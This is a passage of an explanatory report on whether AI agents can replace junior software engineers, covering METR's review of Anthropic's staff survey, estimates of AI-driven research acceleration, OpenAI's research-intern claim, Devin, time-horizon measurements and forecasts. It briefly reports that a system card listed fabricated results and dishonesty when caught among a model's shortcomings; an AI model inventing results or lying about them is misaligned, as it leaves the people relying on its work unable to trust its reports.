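The key question was whether Opus 4.6 could be a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher ("L4") within three months, given modest improvements to its scaffold and tools. Of the 16 respondents, 11 chose the lowest available answer, "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)".

Anthropic then contacted the five who had given a different answer. It reported that they had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic on reflection, and that none of the 16 believed the model met the threshold. METR pointed out that one of the five never directly answered the question, so the correct count was 15, and expected Anthropic to correct its report.

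METR had more serious objections to the survey itself. An employee who thought there was a 45% chance that the model could replace a junior would have had to give the same answer as one who thought there was no chance. The survey opened with a statement that it was one of the main inputs to the ASL-4 decision, and the key question was in a table about capabilities "that we don't expect to see". Both could have nudged people towards a low answer.

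The follow-up conversations could also have biased the result. METR saw no sign of strong pressure in the summaries it received, but Anthropic followed up only with people whose answers implied higher risk. If any of the other 11 had also misread the question, the mistake would have gone unnoticed.

METR also doubted that employees can accurately judge what AI can do. The developers in its first trial believed that AI had made them faster when it had made them slower. Anthropic's staff had the harder task of predicting what a new model could do with better tools, and some may have had little time to use the model.

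METR nevertheless agreed that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. It relied on other evidence, including its own tests and months of public use without credible reports that the model had automated a risky field of science. Mowshowitz also thought the release was acceptable, but he argued in *Claude Opus 4.6* that the system for deciding on releases had broken down.

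Still, staff are well placed to judge how a model compares with a junior engineer, if someone asks them properly. They give the model vague requests, see whether it asks sensible questions, and have to fix its work when it doesn't, none of which shows in a benchmark score. METR recommends a larger sample, neutral wording, and either an option such as "very unlikely (<1% chance)" or letting respondents choose their own percentage. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* suggests having a third party survey or interview the employees and managers.

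Surveys can exaggerate a model's usefulness as well as understate its ability to replace someone. Heavy users of Opus 4.5 estimated that it multiplied their productivity by a median of two and a mean of over three. Wijk suspected these figures were inflated. A model could also double an employee's output without being able to do a junior engineer's job, just as a good compiler could.

Some faults Anthropic has reported in its models have little to do with programming. According to 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report*, the system card for Claude Opus 4.7 listed fabrication, and dishonesty when caught, among the model's greatest shortcomings relative to human staff. A manager can work around a junior who codes slowly, but if a junior invents results, someone has to recheck everything they do.

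### A different threshold

The version of Anthropic's policy in force since July 2026 has a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains that it has two conditions. Anthropic must see, or expect to see, its models' capabilities improve twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research. It must also be plausible that the cause is AI rather than, for example, faster growth in computing power.

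This threshold measures the speed of the company's research instead of comparing a model with an employee. METR's review of the earlier report gives a reason to prefer measuring speed. If AI did all the engineering and ran and analysed every experiment, research could become much faster even though people still chose its direction, and a test only for full automation would not detect the change.

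Applying the new threshold still requires judgement. In its August 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic said that AI made its research significantly faster but did not yet double its speed, according to Benzinga (2026). The company was less confident of this than before because its most concrete task-based tests were saturating.

According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version of the report was less definite. It gave a central estimate just below two and called a figure above two plausible. METR calculated that one indicator in the private version implied 1.97. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the models Anthropic had in mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

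### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR also investigated the speedup from August 12 to October 29, 2026, with the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the staff interviewed about 15 employees and examined training compute, staffing, AI use and benchmark scores for unreleased models. They didn't try those models themselves.

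Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The public part of the evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score.

| Basis of the estimate | Speed relative to the earlier period |
|---|---|
| METR's main analysis of the index | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
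| Other ways of analysing the index | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Index with other companies' models included | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement | about 2 times, but 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising |

METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026. On a simple reading, research would have run at about 1.2 times its earlier pace without AI. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the cause, but it thought factors other than AI had probably played a large role in late 2025. One researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and now tried far more of them. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor.

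Outsiders can't check much of this. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could help other AI developers. METR could disclose the redactions and describe roughly what they covered. Partway through the assessment, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between capabilities and safety.

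### Twelve times faster at work, twice as fast overall

In informal Slack polls, where Anthropic employees voted with emoji reactions, they said that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work in October. Brinsa reports that METR treated the result as very loose evidence. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, argues that this figure and a doubling of the company's overall progress could both be right, even though the first looks far too high beside the second.

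Capabilities improve through better algorithms and more training compute. Suppose each accounted for half of the earlier pace. If compute keeps growing at its old rate, doubling the overall pace requires algorithms to improve three times as fast, because 0.5 + 1.5 = 2. Cotra estimates that they would have to improve two to three times as fast.

Better algorithms in turn require researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. Cotra uses a simple model in which both matter equally:

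Progress on algorithms ∝ √(labour × experiment compute)

With the same experiment compute, doubling progress takes 4 times as much labour and tripling it takes 9 times as much. Good ideas also become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so Cotra guesses that the current speedup in labour is around 10 times, a figure she calls very uncertain. It depends heavily on the assumption that progress grows with the square root of labour. If labour mattered more than experiment compute, a smaller speedup would be enough.

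Cotra compares a tenfold speedup to letting each researcher do ten days of work in a day, and doubts that Anthropic could have achieved the same by hiring any number of people. The speedup is therefore not equivalent to giving each researcher nine junior colleagues. By this measure, a model could be more useful than many junior colleagues and still be unable to replace one of them, because the researcher using it supplies what it lacks.

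METR found that AI could not yet make major contributions to the most important parts of model training without human help, though staff described early signs that this might soon change. Anthropic's current models may therefore be doing much of the research work while people decide what is worth doing.

METR's direct tests of models are consistent with this. Before Claude Mythos 5 came out in June 2026, METR (2026) ran it on 38 of its hardest software tasks. The model solved some that no public model METR had tested could solve, but it occasionally misinterpreted nuanced instructions. On a more open-ended research task, it chose poorly which measures of success to focus on. METR judged that the model probably could not fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. In November, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of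 them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

### OpenAI's research intern

OpenAI set a similar-sounding target. In October 2025, its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company was working towards an intern-level research assistant by September 2026 and a fully automated AI researcher by 2028 (Harvey, 2025, *Sam Altman Reveals OpenAI's Plan to Fully Automate AI Researchers by 2028*). On September 6, 2026, the company announced that it had met the first goal.

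OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) defines a research intern as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Managers at Microsoft also gave new developers well-defined tasks, so this definition reasonably describes an intern's first weeks. But it doesn't include noticing what is missing from a request or deciding what to do next, which managers expect people to learn. OpenAI's announcement is therefore mostly evidence about well-specified tasks.

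The company supports its claim mainly with figures on how its researchers use agents. By mid-August, the median researcher was using more than $600 of AI a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers. Agents across the research organisation ran for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labour. Neither figure measures the quality of the results, and the second includes hours that agents spend on the wrong approach.

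OpenAI also used an AI classifier to judge whether agents had succeeded at researchers' tasks, where it could determine the outcome. Success rates generally rose from January to July. More than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed a human to intervene at least once. A human intern would probably need help during a day's work too, so it is hard to say whether the agents did better or worse than interns without a comparable figure for them.

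People still set OpenAI's research priorities and decide which results to pursue, and very little of what the agents write is high-level planning. Gear Live's *OpenAI Says It Built an 'Automated Research Intern'* (2026) points out that the company set the goal, wrote the definition, took the measurements and graded the result.

### Do agents help teams work together?

Several teams at OpenAI used to hold office hours where researchers could get help with their experiments. Attendance fell in 2026, and one team stopped holding them. Posts in one of the main technical support channels also fell. Staff say that agents are very good at solving problems with the company's research infrastructure.

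Ko and colleagues observed developers at Microsoft and found that coworkers were their most common source of information. Agents at OpenAI seem to have taken over some of that role, probably for questions whose answers are in code and error logs. This saves experts' time, but a new employee who never goes to office hours may take longer to learn who knows what.

In Stack Overflow's 2025 developer survey, around 70% of those who used agents agreed that agents had reduced the time they spent on specific tasks, but only 17% agreed that agents had improved collaboration within their team. Those who disagreed didn't necessarily think collaboration had got worse, since an agent that helps one developer write a patch might not affect the team at all. The question was also about collaboration between people who use agents, rather than whether an agent is a good colleague, and the survey predates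 the current models.

### Two views of Devin

Cognition sells Devin, a coding agent that it markets as a software engineer. In *Devin's 2025 Performance Review* (2025), the company tried to assess Devin against the kind of competency matrix that firms use for human engineers. It found this difficult because Devin's skills weren't clustered around one level, as a person's usually are. Cognition rated Devin as senior at understanding a codebase and junior at carrying out the work, and said it struggled with soft skills.

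Cognition sells Devin, so the favorable parts of its case report deserve some suspicion. It says that Devin has merged hundreds of thousands of pull requests, but that figure doesn't show how many pull requests reviewers rejected or how much help Devin needed. The admission about soft skills is more credible because it doesn't help sell the product. It also agrees with the experiments in which agents that could code well failed to ask for missing information or keep promises to a partner.

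Outside testers had found an earlier version of Devin much less capable. Answer.AI, a research group, gave it 20 tasks and it completed three, according to remio. With so few tasks, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 5% to 36%. The software developer Carl Brown tried to reproduce a freelance job from Cognition's launch video. Brown needed 36 minutes, while Devin spent six hours and failed, ITPro reported.

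These reports suggest that early Devin could not reliably do a junior engineer's coding, let alone the rest of the job. They don't directly contradict Cognition's review, which describes a later version used by paying customers. By Cognition's account, Devin's coding had by then improved enough for companies such as Goldman Sachs to use it, but its soft skills remained weak.

### Learning on the job

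An employer hires a junior engineer partly for what they will learn to do over the next year. In 2025 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argued that the main thing models lack is the ability to learn on the job. If he is right, a model could match a new hire's every skill on the first day and still be a poor replacement.

A developer makes the same complaint in avdi.codes' *Agents Aren't Juniors, They Are Amnesiac Spies*. Their agent correctly applied a named design pattern the first time they asked, where a junior would have needed much more help. But the agent didn't improve, however often they corrected its work.

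Suppose a new hire needs ten corrections in their first month, five in the second and two in the third, while an agent that learns nothing needs six every month. Almost every benchmark would record only the first month, when the agent is easier to work with. After three months, though, the agent has needed 18 corrections and the new hire 17, and the difference keeps growing.

The usual reply is that an agent doesn't have to learn as a person does if it can look things up. After the refund ticket, someone could add a line to the project's notes saying that finance excludes chargebacks, and every later agent could read it. Memory tools let an agent write such notes itself, and a long context (the ability to take in a lot of text at once) lets it read many of them before starting. Unlike a junior's memory, the notes stay with the project when the junior leaves.

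Experiments from 2026 give this reply some support. In Du and colleagues' work on Relic, new agents did better when they received another team's rules as text, and better still when software enforced those rules. Some of the benefit therefore came from not relying on the agents to follow what they had read.

But agents can have information and still use it badly. In SWE-INTERACT, agents often forgot or broke an earlier requirement within a single session while working on a later one. In ICAE-Bench, most models did worse with a request and a full set of separate answers than with an organised specification. A notes file that grows by a few lines after every ticket could easily become just as disorganised as that set of answers.

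Some lessons are also hard to write down. It's easy to note that finance excludes chargebacks, but knowing when a finance request is likely to involve an unstated exception takes judgement, which a junior builds up over many tickets. Kirgis and colleagues' research agents had plenty of written criticism and still didn't redo their weak experiments, so a lack of notes wasn't the problem.

Agents can also improve when their developers release a new model. Tom's Hardware reports that, according to Anthropic, Claude's success rate on the company's hardest and least-specified coding tasks rose 50 percentage points in six months, to 76% in May 2026. These are Anthropic's own figures for its own tasks, but few juniors could improve that much in half a year. If a new model has better judgement, every team that uses it benefits at once.

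A new model still lacks information about a particular company's unwritten rules. The importance of this gap depends on how much of a junior's growth is general skill, which developers can train into the next model, and how much is local knowledge, which somebody has to record. An employer could test this by giving an agent a series of related tickets in one codebase, with and without its notes from earlier tickets, and comparing the number of corrections on the first and fiftieth. Making the same count for a new hire would show whether the notes reduce corrections as much as experience does.

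## Whether the trend on well-specified tasks holds on messier ones

How soon agents could do a junior engineer's whole job depends on what they can do now and how fast they are improving. The most widely used measure of that pace is METR's 50% time horizon, which has grown exponentially for years. But METR measures it on well-specified tasks, and agents may be improving more slowly at the rest of the job.

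### From timed humans to one number

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the measure with a suite of 170 tasks. The shortest, such as picking out the shell script from four file names, take a person a few seconds. A 56-minute task is to write a program that converts data from one format to another, working out the rules from examples. An eight-hour task requires a thirtyfold speedup of a program that tests trading strategies. Software grades every task.

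The researchers measured how long tasks take people using over 800 timed attempts by skilled professionals with about five years of experience on average. They discarded failed attempts and took the geometric mean of the rest, which gives very slow attempts less weight than an ordinary average would. They had no human times for 21 tasks, so they estimated those lengths themselves. Each agent tried each task about eight times.

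For each agent, the researchers fit a curve that predicts its chance of success from the length of the task:

Chance of success = σ(β × (log h − log t))

Here t is how long the task takes a human, and σ(x) = 1 ÷ (1 + e⁻ˣ) turns any number into a probability. The fit estimates β, which sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and h, the 50% time horizon. When t equals h, the two logarithms cancel, so the predicted chance of success is σ(0), or one half.

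Suppose an agent gets these results:

| Length of task for a person | Agent's success rate |
|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 77% |
| 30 minutes | 65% |
| 2 hours | 35% |
| 4 hours | 23% |

With logarithms to base 2, a curve with h = 60 minutes and β = 0.6 fits all four rows. For the half-hour tasks, log 60 − log 30 is 1, so the predicted success rate is σ(0.6), or 65%. The agent's 50% time horizon is therefore one hour, even though none of the tasks took an hour. The same curve gives an 80% horizon of about 12 minutes. This fivefold difference is normal, as Kwa and colleagues found 80% horizons four to six times shorter than 50% horizons.

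The hour in a one-hour horizon is how long the tasks take people, and agents usually finish much faster. The 50% success rate at that length is an average across tasks, not the agent's chance on each one. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

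### Current values

Kwa and colleagues found that the longest horizon doubled every 207 days between 2019 and early 2025. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) enlarged the suite to 228 tasks and estimated a doubling time of 131 days for models released since 2023. The old suite gave 165 days for that period, so the estimated pace depends partly on which tasks METR includes.

The first five rows below come from that update. The last comes from Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*.

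| Model | 50% time horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (first version) | 3.5 min | 1.6 to 6.9 min |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1 h | 32 min to 1 h 46 min |
| o3 | 2 h | 1 h 14 min to 3 h 21 min |
| GPT-5 | 3 h 34 min | 1 h 57 min to 8 h |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 h 20 min | 2 h 50 min to 12 h 9 min |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | about 12 h | 5.3 to 66 h |

The interval for Opus 4.6 is so wide because the suite had few tasks the model couldn't do. Only 31 of the 228 tasks take a person eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on just five of those. By May 2026, METR was warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

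On November 20, 2026, METR published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which gives results from a suite with much longer tasks. Its full title adds that measuring these capabilities is becoming more difficult. Citing The Information, Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026) reports that models such as GPT-6 Astra can now complete tasks that take a person about a work week, and that this time horizon is doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

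A work week is a rough figure, because few people will spend 40 hours on a timed task. It is still longer than an informed forecaster expected. In January 2026, Cotra's median forecast for the end of the year was 24 hours, with a one-in-five chance of more than about 40. The trend on well-specified tasks has shown no sign of slowing down.

### How far to trust the curve

Two outside analyses suggest that the doubling time is more reliable than any single model's horizon. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reworked the human task times, which METR treats as exact. Counting people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%, and a plausible systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation.

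If every task takes twice as long as METR thinks, every horizon doubles and the growth rate stays the same. Only an error that differs between short and long tasks can change the trend. ErnestScribbler points out that stronger professionals may have done the harder tasks, which METR's published data can't rule out. Their times would be too short for a typical professional, so METR would be understating the newest models' horizons and the true trend would be faster.

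Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, questions a different assumption. METR's curve treats each doubling of the time a task takes a human as the same increase in difficulty for an AI. Fithian instead estimated the shape of this relationship from data on 228 tasks and 26 models, and found that difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes but follows METR's assumption fairly closely elsewhere. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

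The horizon rose from 3.5 minutes with GPT-4 to an hour with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which covers almost all of this easy range. Some of that rapid growth probably reflects the tasks more than the models. The easy range did not contribute to the later rise from an hour to a work week.

Both analyses use METR's tasks, so they support the trend on that kind of work but can't show whether it would hold on tasks METR didn't include.

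### A new hire on day one

METR times professionals who have never seen the task's files. To find out how much that matters, Kwa and colleagues used a small set of issues from METR's own codebase. Outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long to fix them as the people who maintained the code. Agents did worse than the maintainers' times predicted but about as well as the contractors' times predicted.

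Suppose the engineer who wrote the export could fix a fully described version of the bug in the refund ticket in 20 minutes. A contractor would need between 1 hour 40 minutes and 6 hours if the same ratios applied. An agent with a two-hour horizon and the slope from the earlier example should succeed 83% of the time based on the engineer's time, but between 28% and 54% of the time based on the contractor's. METR's results suggest that a manager should expect something like the lower figures.

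METR advises people to think of a two-hour task as one that a new hire or freelance contractor could do in two hours, so an agent with an eight-hour horizon can't necessarily do what an established employee does in a day. METR's professionals also have less to work out than most new hires, because they generally get the same instructions as the agents, and those are meant to be complete. A new hire might first have to find out what the finance team means by a refund.

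A new hire also gets faster as they learn the codebase. If knowing the code makes them five times as fast, an agent's two-hour horizon measured against them on their first day shrinks to 24 minutes once they know it. The actual speedup may be smaller, since METR's maintainers may have been better engineers than the contractors. Even so, an agent whose ability stays the same can match a new hire in January and be well behind them by July.

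The trend can also depend on whose working time is used to measure task length. When Kwa and colleagues applied their method to SWE-bench Verified, the horizon doubled about every 70 days, compared with 143 days on their own tasks for models from 2024. The SWE-bench times are estimates for an engineer who already knows the code. Kwa and colleagues suspect that these estimates understate a contractor's time most on the easy tasks.

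A hypothetical example shows why this would matter. Suppose an easy task takes a maintainer 5 minutes and a contractor 50, because the contractor spends most of that time learning the codebase, while a hard task takes the maintainer 4 hours and the contractor 8. If a model progresses from the easy task to the hard one, its horizon grows 48-fold when measured by the maintainer's times but less than 10-fold when measured by the contractor's. A doubling time is therefore meaningful only with a description of the people who were timed.

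### METR's test of messier tasks

Kwa and colleagues also scored their longer tasks on 16 features that make real work messy, such as limited resources, novelty, and an environment that changes during the work. Among tasks of the same length, agents did worse on those with higher messiness scores.

The researchers then divided the tasks into a cleaner group and a messier one and compared progress over time. Success was lower on the messier tasks, but over the range studied it rose at a similar rate in both groups, with no sign of a plateau in the messier one.

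If that pattern held for all of an engineer's work, the gap would be a constant delay. Suppose messiness makes an agent's horizon eight times shorter. Closing that gap takes three doublings, so at 3.6 months per doubling, agents would reach any given horizon on messy work about 11 months later than on clean work. If the horizon on messy work doubled only half as fast, the delay would keep growing.

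The result is encouraging for anyone extrapolating the trend, but it covers a narrow range of messiness. Software can grade even the messiest of these tasks, and each task is self-contained. In a METR note published nine months after the paper, Kwa points out that none of the tasks involves several exchanges with a human. The refund ticket does, because the engineer has to ask the accountant what to include and then satisfy a reviewer. Kwa and colleagues say that their tests don't rule out a meaningfully slower trend on the work needed to automate software engineering jobs.

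Their reading of failed attempts supports the same conclusion. OpenAI's o1 was much less likely than the earlier GPT-4 to repeat an action that had failed. But agents still struggled when they got no clear feedback or had to seek out relevant information. Most of the suite does little to test this context-seeking.

Results from other fields suggest that the growth trend carries over more readily than the length of the time horizons. METR found similar exponential growth in several domains, but very different horizons. According to Kwa, horizons in mathematics were close to those in software, while those for operating a computer by looking at the screen were 40 to 100 times shorter.

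The idea of a horizon may not apply to some kinds of work. Kwa cites SWE-Lancer, a set of freelance programming jobs on which OpenAI found no correlation between a job's price and a model's success rate. Price should be a fair proxy for an engineer's hours, and Kwa doesn't know why the correlation is missing. If success doesn't fall as jobs get longer, the curve of success against job length is flat, and the point where it crosses 50% isn't meaningful. The Center for AI Safety found a similar result on its broader collection of freelance projects.

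### Tasks that need judgement

There is good reason to expect faster progress on work that software can grade, because developers train models by reinforcement learning, which requires some way of telling success from failure. Running a set of tests takes minutes, but finding out whether a new research direction was a good choice may take months. Kwa adds that anything a benchmark can grade automatically can also be used for training. To avoid overstating what models can do in practice, a benchmark's designers would have to make their tasks more realistic than the ones AI companies train on, which is hard.

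METR's November 2026 update included some tasks without quick, objective feedback. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff reportedly found none of the models' work useful. In another, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

News accounts differ on how well the models designed evaluations. Newsroom America, which reported that verdict, also reports that newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 reach a standard METR calls "borderline above the bar", but Faisal reports that no model cleared the bar on judgement-heavy work. Some of the difference may be in wording, since a design could barely meet a minimum standard and still not be one a researcher would use.

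Models a year earlier were "clearly below the bar", according to Newsroom America. Models are therefore getting better at this work too. But two verbal ratings a year apart can't be turned into a doubling time, so they don't show whether judgement is improving as fast as coding. Matt Putz, who worked on the update, expects trends on tasks like these to remain hard to establish.

Although junior engineers aren't usually asked to design evaluations of AI systems, they need some of the same judgement when they decide whether a test would catch the bug or whether a request makes sense.

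### Horizons on real work inside AI companies

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) argues that AI companies' own data contradict the trend. OpenAI and Google have both published figures that can be used to estimate a horizon on their employees' real work. Naam compares the 80% horizon with what benchmark scores imply.

Naam estimates that benchmarks implied an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours for the best models at the start of September 2026. OpenAI's estimate for real work was about 12 minutes and Google's was about 9, so the benchmark horizon was 133 times OpenAI's figure and 177 times Google's. When Naam compares estimates for the same models, the ratios fall to 33 and 41.

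The 26.7 hours is a weak point in the larger comparison, because it was converted from scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index. 50% horizons are usually four to six times longer than 80% ones, so an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours would imply a 50% horizon of more than 100 hours, when METR's suite could then reliably measure only up to 16. If the work week reported for GPT-6 Astra is a 50% horizon, as METR's headline figures normally are, its 80% horizon should be around 8 hours. Even this lower figure is 40 times OpenAI's 12 minutes.

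Naam also addresses the objection that real work may include tasks nobody could complete. Even a small share of these would greatly shorten an 80% horizon. The agent from the first example has an 80% horizon of 12 minutes. If 15% of the tasks people give it are impossible, perhaps because they depend on a file that no longer exists, it must succeed at 94% of the possible tasks to succeed at 80% overall, and it manages that only on tasks shorter than about two and a half minutes. If more than 20% of the tasks are impossible, no agent can have an 80% horizon.

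A manager would count it as good work if an employee recognised that a task was impossible and said so. It could therefore matter a lot whether the companies' figures give agents credit for doing the same.

Naam also found that from June to October 2026, OpenAI's 80% horizon on internal work grew much more slowly than extrapolations of METR's chart predicted. Impossible tasks can't easily explain this slower growth. In the example, a constant share of impossible tasks shortens every model's horizon by the same factor, so the growth rate doesn't change.

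This is some of the most direct evidence that the trend doesn't carry over to real work, but it covers only one company over four months. METR gives every model the same tasks, whereas OpenAI's employees may have given better models harder work, as users in SWE-chat may have. OpenAI could avoid this problem by saving a sample of June's requests, with the code as it stood then, and running each new model on them.

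Newsroom America reports that OpenAI agrees its models do worse on employees' real tasks than on the more easily checked tasks in METR's original suite. People disagree about what the difference means.

### If the missing piece is context

Real tasks come with context that benchmarks leave out, such as previous conversations, a team's habits and the history of the code. The horizon on self-contained tasks could keep doubling without agents getting much better at work that depends on this context, in which case their usefulness to a team would rise slowly.

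The same observation can support the opposite forecast. If agents already have the skill and lack only the context, finding a way to supply it could make them much more useful almost immediately. METR's comparison of contractors and maintainers allows a rough estimate of the gain. If context accounts for the whole difference in speed, and a maintainer's knowledge would help an agent as much as it helps a maintainer, the agent's effective horizon would become 5 to 18 times longer. That is 2.3 to 4.2 doublings, or 8 to 15 months of progress at the current rate.

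Experiments that supplied the missing information have produced smaller gains than this argument suggests. In ICAE-Bench, attaching every answer didn't make up for the lack of an organised specification, and agents on the Remote Labor Index failed most projects despite complete briefs. In Du and colleagues' experiment, another team's written rules helped new agents, but far less than years of working on a codebase seem to help a maintainer. But none of these experiments gave an agent everything a maintainer knows, so a sudden rise remains possible.

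Companies would also have to collect the context, much of which nobody has written down. An agent with access to every document and message would still have to notice that something was missing and ask people for it.

Kwa notes that most work that takes people months requires collaboration, while every task in METR's suite is self-contained. A model with a three-year horizon might be able to do a three-year project with no feedback, or it might need the feedback an employee normally gets from a manager. Kwa says there is no right answer, because METR has no tasks in which an agent and a person go back and forth. The difference matters to a firm deciding whether an agent can replace a junior engineer, because if the agent needs feedback, somebody still has to spend time every week answering its questions and checking its work.

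## How forecasts allow for the gap

Forecasts that turn benchmark trends into a date for automated engineering usually rest on a short argument:

1. The length of benchmark task that agents can complete grows at a steady exponential rate.
2. An agent that can complete benchmark tasks of a given length can also complete real tasks of that length.
3. A job is a set of such tasks.
4. So agents will be able to do the job once their time horizon is long enough.

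The first premise has the most evidence. The time horizons METR measures have grown exponentially since 2019, and faster recently. Even if models are bad at seeking context or collaborating, that can't refute the premise, because METR's tasks hardly require either.

Two findings undermine the second premise. Models that did well on HiL-Bench's tasks when given complete information failed most of them when they had to notice for themselves what was missing. Maintainers also reject many patches that pass a benchmark's tests.

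Collaboration is mainly a problem for the third premise. When asked to add two options to one function, pairs of GPT-5 agents completed both much less often than one agent did alone, even though adding them looks like two tasks. Learning on the job doesn't fit the premise well either, because what a new hire learns from one ticket changes how they do the next.

Cotra defends the third premise. Nobody can split an hour of debugging among several people, but a team can split a month's project into tickets, and a project of several years always has smaller milestones. Many long software projects may therefore be collections of tasks that each take a few weeks. If so, agents that could reliably do 80-hour tasks could make progress on projects of any size, with some agents assigning work to others.

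She thinks this probably won't fully work. People benefit from an understanding of the whole project that tickets don't capture, and dividing six months of work cleanly enough that nobody needs that understanding might take two months. Agents could make up for some of this by keeping far more records than people have the patience for. CooperBench supports her caution, since attempts there to divide closely linked features in advance failed.

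Even if all three premises hold, what counts as "long enough" depends on how reliable the agent must be. In METR's January 2026 note on the limits of time horizons, Kwa warns that some tasks are worth automating only if the agent succeeds more than 98% of the time. An agent that needs help half as often may not halve its supervisor's work, because the remaining failures will probably be harder to sort out.

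### The cost of a constant gap

Suppose agents' horizon on real work is always shorter than their benchmark horizon by the same factor, k. They then reach any given horizon on real work later, by this much:

Delay = doubling time × log₂ k

With a doubling time of 3.6 months, the gap between METR's contractors and maintainers (a k of 5 to 18) adds about 8 to 15 months to a forecast. Even a k of 100 would add only two years.

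A slower trend on messy work matters more. If horizons on that work double every 7 months, roughly METR's long-run pace up to early 2025, they double 3.4 times in two years, while benchmark horizons double 6.7 times. The ratio between the two grows about ninefold, so a fivefold gap becomes a 47-fold gap.

The next table shows how long agents would take to reach a horizon of one working month (167 hours) on real work if their benchmark horizon today is 40 hours.

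| Horizon on real work today | Doubles every 3.6 months | Doubles every 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| 40 hours (no gap) | 7 months | 14 months |
| 8 hours (k = 5) | 16 months | 31 months |
| 2.2 hours (k = 18) | 22 months | 44 months |

At the faster pace, raising k from 5 to 18 adds less than 7 months to the forecast. Slowing the trend while keeping k at 5 adds 15 months. If the job requires a horizon of a working year instead of a month, the larger k still adds less than 7 months, but the slower trend adds 27. Misjudging the trend can therefore put a forecast off by years, compared with months for misjudging k by a factor of three or four.

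Models could also improve faster on messy work than on benchmarks. HiL-Bench's training experiment suggests that developers can teach models to ask better questions, which would shrink k.

Estimates of the gap on real work disagree about its size and trend. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* puts horizons on randomly chosen tasks inside AI companies at a half or a third of those on METR's suite, with no sign that the gap is growing rapidly. Real-work horizons would then lag those on the suite by 4 to 6 months. Naam's ratios of 33 and 41 would make the lag 18 or 19 months, and Naam thinks the gap is widening. Part of the disagreement may come from different standards of success, since Naam uses 80% horizons and the Redwood post discusses 50% horizons.

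### Seven allowances in AI 2027

*AI 2027* is a scenario published in April 2025 by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In it, AI automates coding and then AI research during 2027. *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) explains the estimates behind the scenario's dates.

They forecast the arrival of a "superhuman coder", an AI that does any coding task in AI research 30 times as fast as the company's best engineer. The company must also be able to run 30 agents per human research engineer on 5% of its computing budget. No junior engineer comes close to that speed. The milestone is less demanding than a job in one respect, because people can still choose the ideas and set the priorities.

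One of Lifland and Jurkovic's two methods, "benchmarks and gaps", starts from RE-Bench, a set of automatically scored AI research tasks. They expected agents to match the best humans on it in about 2026. They then listed what such an agent would still lack and estimated how many months it would take to close each gap at the pace of progress in 2024. Professional forecasters from FutureSearch made their own estimates. The table gives the medians in months.

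| Gap | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longer tasks, up to about a month | 18 | 16 | 12.7 |
| Large, complex codebases | 3 | 3 | 11 |
| No tests provided, and a vague description | 6 | 3 | 18.3 |
| Several interacting projects | 1.4 | 1.2 | 2 |
| Skills specific to AI companies | 1.7 | 0.4 | 2.4 |
| Cost and speed | 6.9 | 6 | 13.5 |
| Anything else | 5.5 | 3 | 14.7 |

The columns add up to roughly 43, 33 and 75 months. The actual calculation draws from a wide range for each gap and accounts for AI speeding up research along the way. Its median dates in April 2025 were 2028, 2027 and 2032. The following month, Lifland moved his own median from 2028 to 2030.

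Only the third row deals with underspecified tasks. Lifland puts the delay at 6 months, with an 80% interval from less than one month to almost four years, and FutureSearch puts it at 18.3 months. If horizons double every 4.5 months, the rate Lifland and Jurkovic used in their other method, a 6-month delay corresponds to a horizon 2.5 times shorter, and an 18.3-month delay corresponds to one about 17 times shorter.

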